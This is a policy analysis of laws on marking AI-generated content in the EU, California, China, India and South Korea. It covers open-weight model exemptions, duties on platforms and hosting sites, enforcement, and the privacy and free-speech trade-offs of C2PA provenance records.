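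Amazon, Apple, Adobe, xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, ByteDance and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories. They still have to obey Article 50 if they provide generative systems in the EU, and some, including Adobe and xAI, already mark their output. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple and ElevenLabs among the companies Google has worked with to promote trust across platforms. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence that a company doesn't mark its content.

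### Why models fall outside the duty

Open-source developers don't get a general exemption from Article 50. If they release a finished system, such as an image generator with an interface, they must mark its output. But the duty doesn't cover a model on its own, because a model is only a component of an AI system. The Commission merely encourages developers to build marking into models and other components they publish separately.

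It isn't always obvious when a model becomes a system. A file of weights is a model, but if the developer adds code for generating pictures and a simple web page for entering prompts, the package looks much more like a system. Developers who want to avoid the marking duty therefore have a reason to publish only the weights and let others add the rest.

The European Commission's *First draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2025), published in December, placed demands on model developers. The *Second draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) followed in March, with comments open until March 30. In the final version, from June, these demands are voluntary. Developers are "encouraged" to put watermarks in their models and to provide a detector before they release a model. The Code also invites them to help the companies that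 build on their work.

The change fits the Act better than a firm demand would have. Bontcheva and colleagues use "will" for measures that a signatory must take to comply with Article 50, and Article 50 doesn't apply when a developer releases only a model.

A developer can still sign the Code for a model, and the provider commitments then apply to that model. Black Forest Labs, which publishes open image models, has signed the provider section. The public list doesn't show whether it signed for its downloadable models, the services it runs itself, or both.

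Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and the Commission says that marking can be part of this work where appropriate. This gives regulators some influence over a few large developers, but it is much weaker than a requirement to watermark every open-weight model.

### An app built on an unmarked model

Suppose a small company in Lisbon downloads an open-weight image model with no mark in its weights. In October 2026 it launches an app that runs the model on the company's servers.

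The Lisbon company is the provider because the app carries its name. It must mark every picture even though the model's developer didn't. It can buy a watermarking service or use an open one, add the watermark after the model has made the picture, and then sign a C2PA record. It also needs a detector, which can come from the same supplier. Using a supplier doesn't shift the legal responsibility, so the company still has to show that the marks work. It had no grace period because it launched the app after August 2.

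A news site uses the app to make a realistic picture of a flood at a real station. The site is a deployer, so it must add a visible label. A commuter uses the same app to make a similar picture and posts it as a joke. The commuter doesn't have to label the picture, but the app still adds both hidden marks, a C2PA record and a watermark. The platform then re-encodes the picture and discards the C2PA record, which the Act allows. If the watermark survives, someone who suspects the picture is AI-generated can still check it.

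A second commuter downloads the same model to her powerful home computer, runs it with free software that adds no mark, and posts a third picture of the flood.

| Person or company | Hidden marks | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that published only the model | Encouraged | No duty |
| Lisbon company that provides the app | Required | Encouraged to offer the option |
| News site that publishes the deepfake | No separate duty | Required |
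| Commuter who uses the app | No duty, but the app adds the marks | No duty |
| Commuter who runs the model at home | Probably no duty for anyone | No duty |
| Platform that shows the pictures | Encouraged to preserve them | Encouraged to help people identify AI content |

The first two pictures reach the platform with hidden marks and the third doesn't, though all three may look the same. The result could change if the free software counts as an AI system in its own right, because its provider would then have to build in marking. Even then, the second commuter could delete the marking code before making her picture.

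### Arguments about extending the duty to models

The main argument for leaving model developers out of the marking duty is that they don't control the final product. One model may end up in a photo editor, a medical device and a video game, and each product may need different marks or none. The company that runs the finished system can sign metadata on its own servers and replace a weak watermark without retraining the model, while a developer can't update copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

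A duty on models would also be difficult to meet with current technology, because watermarks in the weights often fade after fine-tuning. Article 50 requires only what is technically feasible, so even a rule that covered models might not require a durable mark in the weights. Large companies could afford to go to court over whether it does, but a university group that publishes a model for free might stop publishing it.

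Critics of the exemption can argue that it makes every app developer solve the same problem. If a developer put a good watermark in a model before release, thousands of apps could inherit it. The Commission similarly calls marking in the model particularly helpful to companies further down the chain. Leaving the watermark out moves the work from a few specialist developers to many small companies that may know nothing about watermarks.

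The audit of 50 image generators supports this criticism, since companies that ran their own models were much more likely to mark their images than the others. The Act may have narrowed this gap since then, but passing marks from developer to app remains voluntary under it.

The exemption matters most for people who run models themselves. If an app's provider obeys the law, the app's pictures will be marked even if the model doesn't mark them itself. Nobody has a similar duty to mark the picture that the second commuter made at home, though a watermark built into the model's weights would probably have marked it.

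A modest rule could require developers to supply working marking code with each model and switch it on by default. This would put little burden on developers and would mark the output of people who never change the settings, but it wouldn't stop anyone who wanted an unmarked picture. Requiring durable marks in the weights would achieve more but seems premature.

### Private users

The visible-label duty covers only professional use. The Commission's examples of personal use include students' homework, deepfakes of family members, and deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. Audience size isn't part of the test, so a deepfake made as a private joke can stay exempt even if it reaches ten million people.

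Someone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally, and so is anyone who makes a deepfake for an employer or a client. An influencer who makes deepfakes for a channel with regular advertising income should therefore label them. But viewers usually can't tell whether an account earns money, so they can't tell whether a missing label breaks the law.

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most of the deepfakes in their sample had no label. Some of the missing labels may have been violations, but others may have been on posts by private people, who didn't have to add one. The figure therefore measures how often viewers go without a label and can't be read as a rate of lawbreaking.

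There is good reason to exempt private users, since a rule that covered them would make people consider a legal duty before sending a silly picture to friends, and authorities could never check more than a tiny fraction of what people share. Private users can still face consequences under other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation. However, the exemption means that a convincing fake can spread widely with only the provider's hidden marks to identify it.

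### Platforms

A platform that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI-generated content, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to do either. This leaves a large gap in practice, because most platforms strip the signed metadata that the Code requires providers to add.

The Code does little to close this gap, because it only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. Meta, Google and Microsoft have therefore signed the provider section without committing Instagram, YouTube or LinkedIn to keep C2PA records. Each company must mark the output of its own generators, but its platform can discard the metadata from uploaded files.

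Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including AI-generated disinformation. The Commission notes that hidden marks can help them do this. A regulator could argue that a platform that ignores readable marks is not doing enough. But the platform can choose other measures, so this rule is weaker than a direct ban on stripping marks.

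### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. These should include products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. National authorities supervise most other companies, including the one in Lisbon. Anyone can complain to these authorities.

This division makes national authorities responsible for many of the small apps that did worst in the 2025 audit, and several countries were slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

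Poland's AI office began work on October 28. It is the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The office can inspect companies, order them to fix or stop using a system, and impose fines. Phoenix also reports that common EU standards for marking and detection are still being developed, so inspectors have no agreed technical test to apply.

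As of December 5, 2026, three days after the grace period for older systems ended, no authority appears to have fined anyone for unmarked AI output. Inspectors will find it easiest to prove a case against a provider that adds no mark at all, since they can generate a picture with the system and check the file. An unmarked picture on social media is much weaker evidence, because although the provider may have broken the law, the platform may have stripped the mark, or someone may have made the picture at home with a model that doesn't add one.

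## Marking laws in California, China, India and South Korea

California, China, India and South Korea all require AI companies to mark some of their systems' output, but they differ in how much choice they leave companies and users. California requires only a hidden mark. China requires both hidden and visible marks, though a user can ask for a copy without the visible one. India requires both and forbids companies to let users remove either. In South Korea, companies can usually choose between a hidden mark and a visible label, but a realistic fake must carry a label that people will notice.

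### California's original rules

California lawmakers have been following a three-step plan to mark AI content as fake, mark a good part of genuine content as real, and show people both kinds of mark online, according to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the latest changes by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 942 took the first step in 2024. AB 853 added the other two in 2025 and delayed the starting date for AI companies from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

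The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) at first applied only to companies whose generative AI system had more than a million monthly visitors or users and was open to the public in California. These companies had three main duties:

- They had to put a hidden mark in every image, video or sound recording that the system created. The mark had to give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.
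- They had to offer users a visible label, which users could decline.
- They had to provide a free tool for checking whether content came from their system.

California's law has never required marks on text, although its definition of generative AI includes systems that generate text. A California company can therefore release a chatbot with no text watermark, as long as it marks any pictures the chatbot makes.

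Under SB 942, a company that licensed its system to others also had to require them by contract to keep the system capable of adding the hidden mark. If the company learned that a licensee had disabled the mark, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

### What SB 1000 changed

These rules lasted 59 days. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The bill's text on CalMatters, a Californian news site that tracks legislation, and a comparison by the law firm behind Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) show the main differences:

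| | August 2 to September 29, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Producers of public systems with over a million monthly users | Producers of any public system |
| Hidden mark | Compulsory | Compulsory where technically feasible |
| Visible label | The company must offer it | No duty |
| Checking tool | The company's own | The company's own or a suitable outside tool |
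| Licensee that disables the mark | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | End the licence or send a notice within 72 hours |
| Exempt entertainment | Games, television, streaming, films and interactive experiences not made by users | Only video games not made by users |

Removing the user threshold closes a gap, since small apps did worst in the 2025 audit, but it also affects hobbyists. A developer's blog post, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, written while the bill was still before the legislature, gives the example of someone who modifies the Stable Diffusion image model and posts the result online. That hobbyist has the same basic duties as Google if a person in Sacramento can download the modified model.

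These duties are easier to meet because a hobbyist, for example, can link to an outside tool that recognises the model's marks instead of running a detection service. The penalty is $5,000 per violation for every provider, and each day counts separately, so a provider that left out marks for a year could owe about $1.8 million. That would ruin most small developers but have little effect on a large company.

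TechNet, a technology industry group, had asked for an exemption for systems sold to businesses, because a provider can't control what its customers make. SB 1000 has no such exemption, although a tool that only one company's staff can use probably isn't "publicly accessible".

### Why California dropped the visible option

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, argued that visible labels may lead people to assume that a labeled picture is suspect and an unlabeled one is genuine, when neither may be true. SB 1000's opening findings add that visible and hidden marks can contradict each other, which damages trust in both.

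The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy supported most of the bill but opposed this change. In its view, a visible label is still the easiest way for a consumer to find out where content came from.

The old option probably did little to expose deception, because someone trying to fool people would have declined the label. It mainly served honest users, and companies can still offer it to them. But the change makes viewers more dependent on platforms, which have to read the hidden mark and tell people about it, and often don't.

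### What the hidden mark must contain

SB 1000 requires a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A C2PA record alone seems too fragile to meet this standard. The law allows the mark to link to a permanent website, so a company could put an identifier in an invisible watermark and keep the required details online. The format must also follow widely recognised industry standards or work with them.

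The mark must now record whether the AI system created or altered the content. This may help with a trick that the Assembly committee describes, in which someone makes genuine evidence look fake by running a real photograph through an AI system that adds an AI watermark and changes nothing else. An "altered" mark is less misleading than a "created" mark, though it could still make people doubt the photograph.

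Systems don't have to mark what the law calls minor modifications, such as cropping, resizing, sharpening, colour changes and removing background noise. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, pointed out that cropping, though exempt, breaks the link between a C2PA record and its file. It asked the legislature to make AI systems write an updated record that refers to the original. SB 1000 as passed has no such requirement, so a company may be able to argue that its cropping tool can lawfully produce a file with no valid record.

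SB 1000 exempts assistive technology until 2029. Disability Rights California had warned that some people with conditions such as ALS and cerebral palsy speak through AI voices, and that a mark could misrepresent their words as synthetic or reveal their disability. From January 1, 2029, the mark must record whether the system mainly serves as assistive technology. This addresses the first concern but worsens the second, because anyone who checks the recording may learn that the speaker has a disability.

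### When a licensee turns off the mark

SB 1000's early drafts kept the duty to end a licence and cut the deadline from 96 hours to 72. The final version lets the company either end the licence or send a notice if it knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the mark.

Suppose a company learns at noon on Monday that a licensee has disabled marking in its copy of an image generator:

1. By noon on Thursday, the company must end the licence or notify the licensee.
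2. A licensee that receives the notice on Thursday has until noon the following Monday to restore the mark or stop using the system. It must also tell the company which it did.
3. If the licensee does neither, or doesn't reply, the company must report it to California's attorney general.

The first deadline is shorter than before, but a company that chooses to send a notice can legally leave the unmarked system running for a week, compared with four days under the old rule. However, a company may be more willing to act if it can warn a paying customer before cutting off access.

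The change followed a dispute over open-source software. In June 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in opposing the duty to revoke licences. They argued that open-source licences are designed to be permanent, so that people can build on one another's code without fear of losing permission. They also noted that anyone who modifies and offers an AI system already has their own duty to mark. They wanted the law to let developers comply by describing good practice in their documentation.

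In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) rejected this argument on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free and open-source software. Permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add further terms, and a marking requirement could be one of them. The GPL, a family of licences that require people to share modified code on the same terms, already ends the rights of anyone who breaks its conditions. Kühn added that no widely used AI system is truly open source.

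Kühn's reading of the licences is persuasive, but his last point is less so. He was writing mostly about hosted services such as Microsoft's Copilot, whereas Black Forest Labs publishes image models that people download. Those people could lose a permission they rely on, whether or not the models meet a strict definition of open source.

WITNESS also supported ending the licences of licensees that strip out marking, because otherwise they could keep operating indefinitely. It warned that if some AI content has a clear mark and similar content doesn't, people will learn that marks are unreliable.

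The final text is closer to what GitHub's group wanted. A developer must tell licensees about their legal duties when it grants the licence, but doesn't have to monitor the licensees. If an unknown person downloads a model and disables the mark, the developer has nobody to notify. That person doesn't have to mark pictures made at home unless they also offer the modified system to the public.

### Websites that host models

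From January 1, 2027, AB 853 forbids websites to "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't add the hidden mark. The rule covers any site that lets Californians download a system's source code or model weights, such as Hugging Face or GitHub. It has no minimum size, so a university's download page could also qualify.

SB 1000 extended the reach of this rule without amending it. Hosting sites previously had to consider only systems with more than a million monthly users, but now they have to consider almost every downloadable system that makes images, video or sound.

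It is hard to tell what a downloadable model must do to comply. A watermark in the weights, such as Stable Signature, could identify the developer and the model, but it couldn't give the time of creation or a unique number for each picture. Separate code could add those details, but users can delete it.

The developer's blog post describes two readings of the law. If what is "technically feasible" depends on what users can do with a downloaded model, open-weight developers may have to do very little. If it doesn't, publishing an open image model in California could be illegal, since no known mark is extraordinarily difficult to remove from a model that the user controls. The first reading seems more likely, because the legislature put the feasibility condition at the start of the whole duty. A court could also choose a middle reading, such as requiring developers to include working marking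 code that is on by default.

The word "knowingly" protects a hosting site that doesn't know a model is unmarked, but a user's complaint might be enough to give it that knowledge. According to the blog post, cautious sites will block downloads in California, filter models automatically, or accept only models whose developers promise compliance. The last option would take little effort, but the site would learn little about whether the marks work.

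### Large platforms

California will also impose duties on platforms from January 1, 2027. AB 853 created these duties, and AB 2713, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1000, rewrote them before they took effect. They apply to social media, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services that have had more than two million unique monthly users.

According to AB 2713's text, also on CalMatters, each platform must:

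- check whether content has provenance data embedded in it, attached to it or otherwise associated with it;
- tell users clearly if that data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera or other recording device;
- let users inspect the data, which it can display itself, link to, or offer as a download;
- avoid knowingly removing the data from content that people upload, view or download, to the extent technically feasible.

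AB 853's original ban on removal did not mention downloads. LinkedIn would probably have to stop giving viewers copies without the C2PA record. A platform that offers provenance data as a download must use a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. Otherwise someone could attach a genuine photograph's record to a fake.

The duties apply only to data that follows or works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA records clearly qualify, but a company's own watermark may not, even if it is the only mark left after a screenshot. A platform could therefore meet its duty to read C2PA records and still miss a picture that has only a SynthID watermark.

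The ban on removal has a second weakness. A platform that discards the record as a side effect of resizing a picture could argue that it did not do so "knowingly", although the published tests of stripping would make that argument hard to sustain.

The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes one of the new protections as "Prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". This appears to refer to AB 2713, whose ban applies only to large platforms, so it doesn't stop an ordinary user from cropping out a label or deleting a file's metadata.

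### Cameras and phones

California will also require marks on genuine recordings from devices first produced for sale in the state on or after January 1, 2028. The rule covers cameras, phones with cameras or microphones, and voice recorders. The mark must give the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date.

The device must add this mark by default but let the user leave it out, a choice California doesn't give people who use image generators. The difference makes sense for safety, since a record of when and how someone took a picture could help identify a witness.

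Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs only photographs edited with AI, which would not be enough for a new phone under this rule. But owners can keep using older devices, so most photographs will remain unsigned for years after 2028. Manufacturers also need to comply only where doing so is technically feasible and fits widely adopted standards.

### China's two labels

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025. They cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes, so their scope is wider than California's. The measures require both visible and embedded identifiers for most content that could mislead people, although *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, summarises the rule as requiring "visible or embedded identifiers".

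The visible label must be easy to notice. A text needs a notice at a suitable point, such as the beginning or end, and a sound recording needs a spoken notice or a distinctive audio signal. A video needs a label on its opening frame and around the player. If the service lets users download or copy the content, the file must include the visible label. A national technical standard specifies sizes. For example, the lettering on a picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side.

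The hidden label goes in the file's metadata. It records that AI made the content and gives the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage companies to add an invisible watermark but don't require one, so the compulsory hidden label is easy to lose.

The service may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and the user agreement explains that the user is then responsible for labelling the content. The service must also keep a log, including who received the copy, for at least six months. A designer in Shanghai could request a picture of a flooded station without the visible label for a poster, but the file would still contain the metadata label.

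If the designer uses this option and posts the picture online, she must still declare that AI made it and use the platform's labelling tool. If she doesn't, the authorities can use the log to trace her. Google has a similar setting for turning off visible labels, but its announcement didn't mention making the user responsible for labelling.

### What Chinese platforms must check

China requires platforms to look for marks when people upload content. Their notice to viewers depends on what they find:

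| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |
| None of these | Nothing |

In the first three cases, the platform must also write its name or code and a reference number into the file's metadata. If someone moves the picture to another site, the new platform can see where it came from.

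This system doesn't depend entirely on the company that made the picture, because the platform may still recognise signs of AI if someone runs a model at home that doesn't mark its output. But detection software makes mistakes, so a genuine photograph could get the "suspected" notice and a good fake could get none. Viewers might then trust the fake more because the platform labels so many others.

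App stores must also ask developers whether an app generates AI content and check how it labels the results. According to Xinhua, app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have tightened their checks and re-examined apps they already offered.

The measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to provide tools for doing so. This ban is much broader than California's, which doesn't cover ordinary users. However, Chinese authorities would have to show that the removal was malicious.

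### Enforcement in China

China has taken far more visible action than the other countries. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), a guide for foreign businesses, reports that enforcement intensified during 2026 and names labelling as one of the main reasons. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, penalised ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image and video generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations.

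Labelling has also become part of routine inspections. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes cases that the regulator published on September 15 as examples for other companies. One concerned AI labels, and others concerned weak passwords, data leaks and facial recognition.

The largest figures are harder to interpret. In September, Xinhua reported that the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps in a campaign against the misuse of AI. This was the campaign's second phase, according to *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. In the first phase, which began in April, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, removed over six million items and penalised 26,000 accounts.

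Most of these cases may not have involved missing labels, because the second phase also targeted violent content, impersonation, false information and harm to children. A more relevant figure comes from a separate action against false content without AI labels, in which the authorities dealt with 13,421 accounts, according to a headline from 香港中通社.

None of these numbers shows what share of China's AI content has a label. Xinhua reports that the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot have "stepped up compliance", but this is the regulator's own assessment.

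The measures apply mainly to online services, platforms and people who post content, and don't set separate rules for developers who only publish model weights. But the regulator is paying more attention to open models. Mills reports that the regulator's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, extends oversight to them, and 香港中通社 notes that the first phase of the campaign removed nine open-source datasets.

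### India

India added marking rules to its regulations for online services on February 10, 2026. They took effect ten days later, with no further grace period. The rules cover images, video and sound that AI or other software has created or changed, if they show people or events in a way that people could mistake for reality. Cartoons and AI-written text don't need a label.

A service that lets people make such content must add a prominent visible label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the beginning. It must also embed permanent metadata or another hidden mark where technically feasible, including a unique identifier that points to the service. The service can't let users remove or hide either kind of mark.

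This rule on marking settings is the strictest among the four jurisdictions. A paid tier without the visible label would break it if the content looked real.

Social media platforms with at least five million registered users in India must also ask people whether an upload is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the upload if it is. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. This may deter a large platform more than a modest fixed fine would, because the platform could then face claims over the content itself.

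The rules exempt several everyday uses:

- routine editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction and compression, if it doesn't distort the meaning;
- ordinary documents, presentations and teaching materials, unless they amount to false records;
- changes that improve accessibility, translation or searchability without altering any important part of the content.

India originally proposed that a visible label cover at least 10% of a picture or the first 10% of a recording. The final rules drop the percentage and require only that the label be easy to notice. This gives companies more freedom over design, but inspectors have no simple measurement to apply.

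The ban on removing marks applies to the service, not to someone who edits the file elsewhere. The rules also fit poorly with downloadable models, because they assume that a company runs a service through which people create or share content. A developer who only publishes weights therefore probably has no duty to mark content. If someone uses those weights to make a realistic picture and posts it on a large platform, the platform must still ask whether the picture is AI-generated and check the answer.

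### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires businesses that provide generative AI to tell users in advance that a product uses AI and to mark the output as AI-generated. The duty covers text as well as images, sound and video.

For ordinary output, the business can use either a label that people can see or hear, or a mark that only software can read. If it chooses the hidden mark, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. A user could therefore see the notice in the app and download a picture that carries only a watermark, and the next person to receive the picture wouldn't see the notice.

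The rule is stricter for images, video and sound that people could easily mistake for reality, which the business must mark so that users can clearly recognise them as AI-generated. The notice on an artistic or creative work can be less intrusive, so that it doesn't spoil people's enjoyment. Businesses don't have to give notice when the use of AI is obvious, or when they use the system only for internal work.

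Someone who only uses an AI service doesn't count as an AI business under the Act. A film studio that makes a scene with another company's video generator therefore has no marking duty, although the generator's provider does. The Act also doesn't forbid users from removing marks. A user can crop the label out of a realistic picture and post the result without breaking the Act, though laws on fraud, elections or sexual images may still apply.

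The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A business can be fined directly for failing to tell users in advance that it uses AI, but it can be fined for failing to mark its output only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so businesses have faced little financial risk during 2026.

South Korea has no special marking rule for open-weight models. A company that builds a public service on such a model must mark the service's output. The Act is less clear about a developer who only publishes the weights, and it places no marking duty on someone who runs them at home for personal use.

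### How the laws compare

In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that drafted the provider section of the EU's marking code described the European rules as "aligned with" California's. The two laws align on the basic duty to put hidden marks on images, video and sound, but they treat platforms and downloadable models very differently.

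| | Who must mark | What can be switched off or left out | Who answers for removal | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Anyone who produces a public system for images, video or sound; device makers from 2028 | The visible label; also the hidden mark on a user's own camera or phone | Large platforms from 2027, if they act knowingly; licensees that ignore a notice | Covered where marking is feasible; hosting sites can't knowingly offer unmarked systems from 2027 |
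| China | AI services; platforms; people who post AI content | The visible label, if the user asks and the service keeps a log | Anyone who removes a label maliciously or supplies tools for doing so | No separate rule, but people must declare the output when they post it |
| India | Services that make realistic images, video or sound; large social media platforms | Neither mark | Services that let users remove marks | Weights alone probably not covered |
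| South Korea | Businesses that provide generative AI | Either the hidden mark or the visible label, except on realistic fakes | Nobody under the AI Basic Act | No special rule; duty on published weights unclear |
| European Union | System providers for hidden marks; professional users for visible labels on deepfakes and some text | The visible label, except where a professional user must add one | Nobody directly under Article 50; code signatories restrict removal in their terms | Weights alone exempt; finished systems covered |

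## Arguments for letting people leave marks out

The case for optional marking is strongest for genuine recordings, because a signed record of when and where someone took a photograph can endanger them. It is weaker for AI-generated pictures, because a mark can identify the generator without identifying the user.

Critics of compulsory marking also argue that it forces people to speak, misdescribes their work and burdens small developers, and that the technology can't do all that has been promised. Most of these objections concern visible labels or particular details in a record, so they more often support leaving out part of a mark than all of it.

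### How a record can expose someone

In July 2026 the human rights group WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which explores this risk through fictional scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* reproduces one about a documentary filmmaker. She uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed the software, and by default it attaches her account details to every file she exports.

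She later films a confrontation between managers and workers organising without official recognition. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but her name goes with it. The setting to leave her name out was in an advanced panel she had never opened. She needed software that left such details out unless she chose to add them, since a right to leave them out would not have helped her.

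Leaving out the name may not be enough either. WITNESS describes several other ways to identify someone:

- **Patterns across files.** Times, places and device identifiers may reveal little in one photograph, but months of them can map an activist's movements.
- **The tool's signature.** A human rights organisation removes its name from footage of a war zone, but it has signed other work openly with the same unusual tool. Anyone who compares the records can guess who filmed the war zone.
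- **Server logs.** Signing a file may involve contacting outside servers for a time-stamp or a certificate check. Checking someone else's file may do the same, so a log could show who looked into which picture.
- **New laws.** A government could require journalists to register their identity before they can sign anything, without changing the C2PA standard at all.

These scenarios show what the technology permits but don't establish how often such harms occur. Older kinds of metadata have exposed real people, though. WITNESS's slides, *Harms modelling in the C2PA*, cite the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee and recurring cases in human rights work. According to World Privacy Forum, C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment that tools built on the standard "may result in human rights violations".

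### Recording how, but not who

Supporters of compulsory marking can reply that a mark needs to record only how content was made. The European Commission takes this position in paragraph 94 of its guidelines on the EU's marking duty. It says providers should not process information about the content's creator for marking, and should delete any other personal data as soon as they no longer need it for detection. It also doesn't require them to keep a full history of the file.

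WITNESS proposes a similar division in its comments on the second draft of the EU's code of practice. It separates "system provenance", which covers the tools, models and operations behind a file, from personal details that could lead back to an individual. It wants system provenance to be compulsory and personal details to be protected by default. So although WITNESS has done the most to describe the surveillance risk, it is not asking for marking of AI output to be optional. In WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, Jacobo Castellanos, who presented the July report, calls provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust".

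A mark that doesn't name the user can still make them identifiable to some people. A hosted image generator can sign every user's pictures with the same company certificate, so the certificate doesn't distinguish one user from another. But the mark may contain the time and a unique identifier, as California requires, and the company may keep records of which account made which picture. The company, or a government that can order it to hand over those records, could then identify someone who made a satirical picture of a president, even if the public could not.

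Cameras are harder to make anonymous because each device may have its own certificate. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains that the authority that issued a certificate can always recognise it, and compares four ways to protect the signer:

| Method | Can viewers link two pictures to the same signer? | Can the issuer recognise the signer? | Does the current C2PA standard support it? |
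|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate that the signer makes | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for every picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signature | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Partly |

An artist who wants a consistent pseudonym can use a certificate they made themselves, but that kind of certificate can't prove that a photographer works for a particular news agency. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture, so strangers can't link two photographs to one phone, but the issuer could still trace each certificate.

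The last two methods also protect the signer from the issuer. With an unlinkable signature, a photographer could prove that she belongs to an agency's network without revealing which member she is. With a zero-knowledge proof, she signs the picture as usual, then replaces the signature with a mathematical proof that a valid one existed. The proof shows that her certificate came from a trusted authority without revealing which certificate it was. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but existing C2PA checking software would have to be changed to read the results.

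The reply is therefore convincing for AI-generated pictures, as long as providers don't keep records that link each mark to an account. For genuine photographs, it depends on technology that cameras don't yet use. Even a fully anonymous signature wouldn't hide a location stored elsewhere in the provenance record, and the photographer might still be identified if only a few people could have taken the picture from that spot.

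A photographer who doesn't sign a real picture gives up some evidence that it is real, and the loss is mostly hers, whereas leaving the mark off a realistic AI picture takes information away from everyone who sees it.

### Removing selected details

Redaction lets someone keep a record but remove part of it. Suppose a photographer at a real flooded station has a C2PA record containing a statement that gives her camera model and exact location. An editing tool can replace that statement with one that gives only the camera model, then sign an updated record.

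The World Privacy Forum describes two limits on redaction. First, nobody can redact the statements about what happened to the file, such as a crop, a colour change or the addition of a watermark, because C2PA considers them essential to the file's history. Second, the updated record shows that a redaction took place and may show what type of information is missing. A viewer may then know that a photographer hid her location, which could itself attract attention.

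Redaction also can't change copies that people have already shared. It works best before the first upload, when the photographer may not yet know that the picture is dangerous.

WITNESS proposed letting AI companies that sign the EU code remove personal information from a provenance record when the person it concerns asks, or when the company decides that the record doesn't need it. The exception would cover only that information. Some systems offer a much less precise choice. One large content delivery network told World Privacy Forum that it always discards the whole record if a customer switches off the C2PA setting.

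### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things, as well as its power to silence them. A law that requires a comedian to label a parody "AI-generated" may do both, because the comedian has to choose between spoiling the joke and not publishing it.

The leading case concerns two Californian laws on election deepfakes. One of them, AB 2839, let people sue over realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. It allowed parody if the creator added a disclaimer, in a set format, that the content was digitally manipulated. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan", challenged the law with the satirical site The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert.

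In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for the humorists and permanently blocked AB 2839. Judge John Mendez found that the law singled out speech by topic, punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and gave some speakers easier rules than others. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that the law restricted more speech than necessary.

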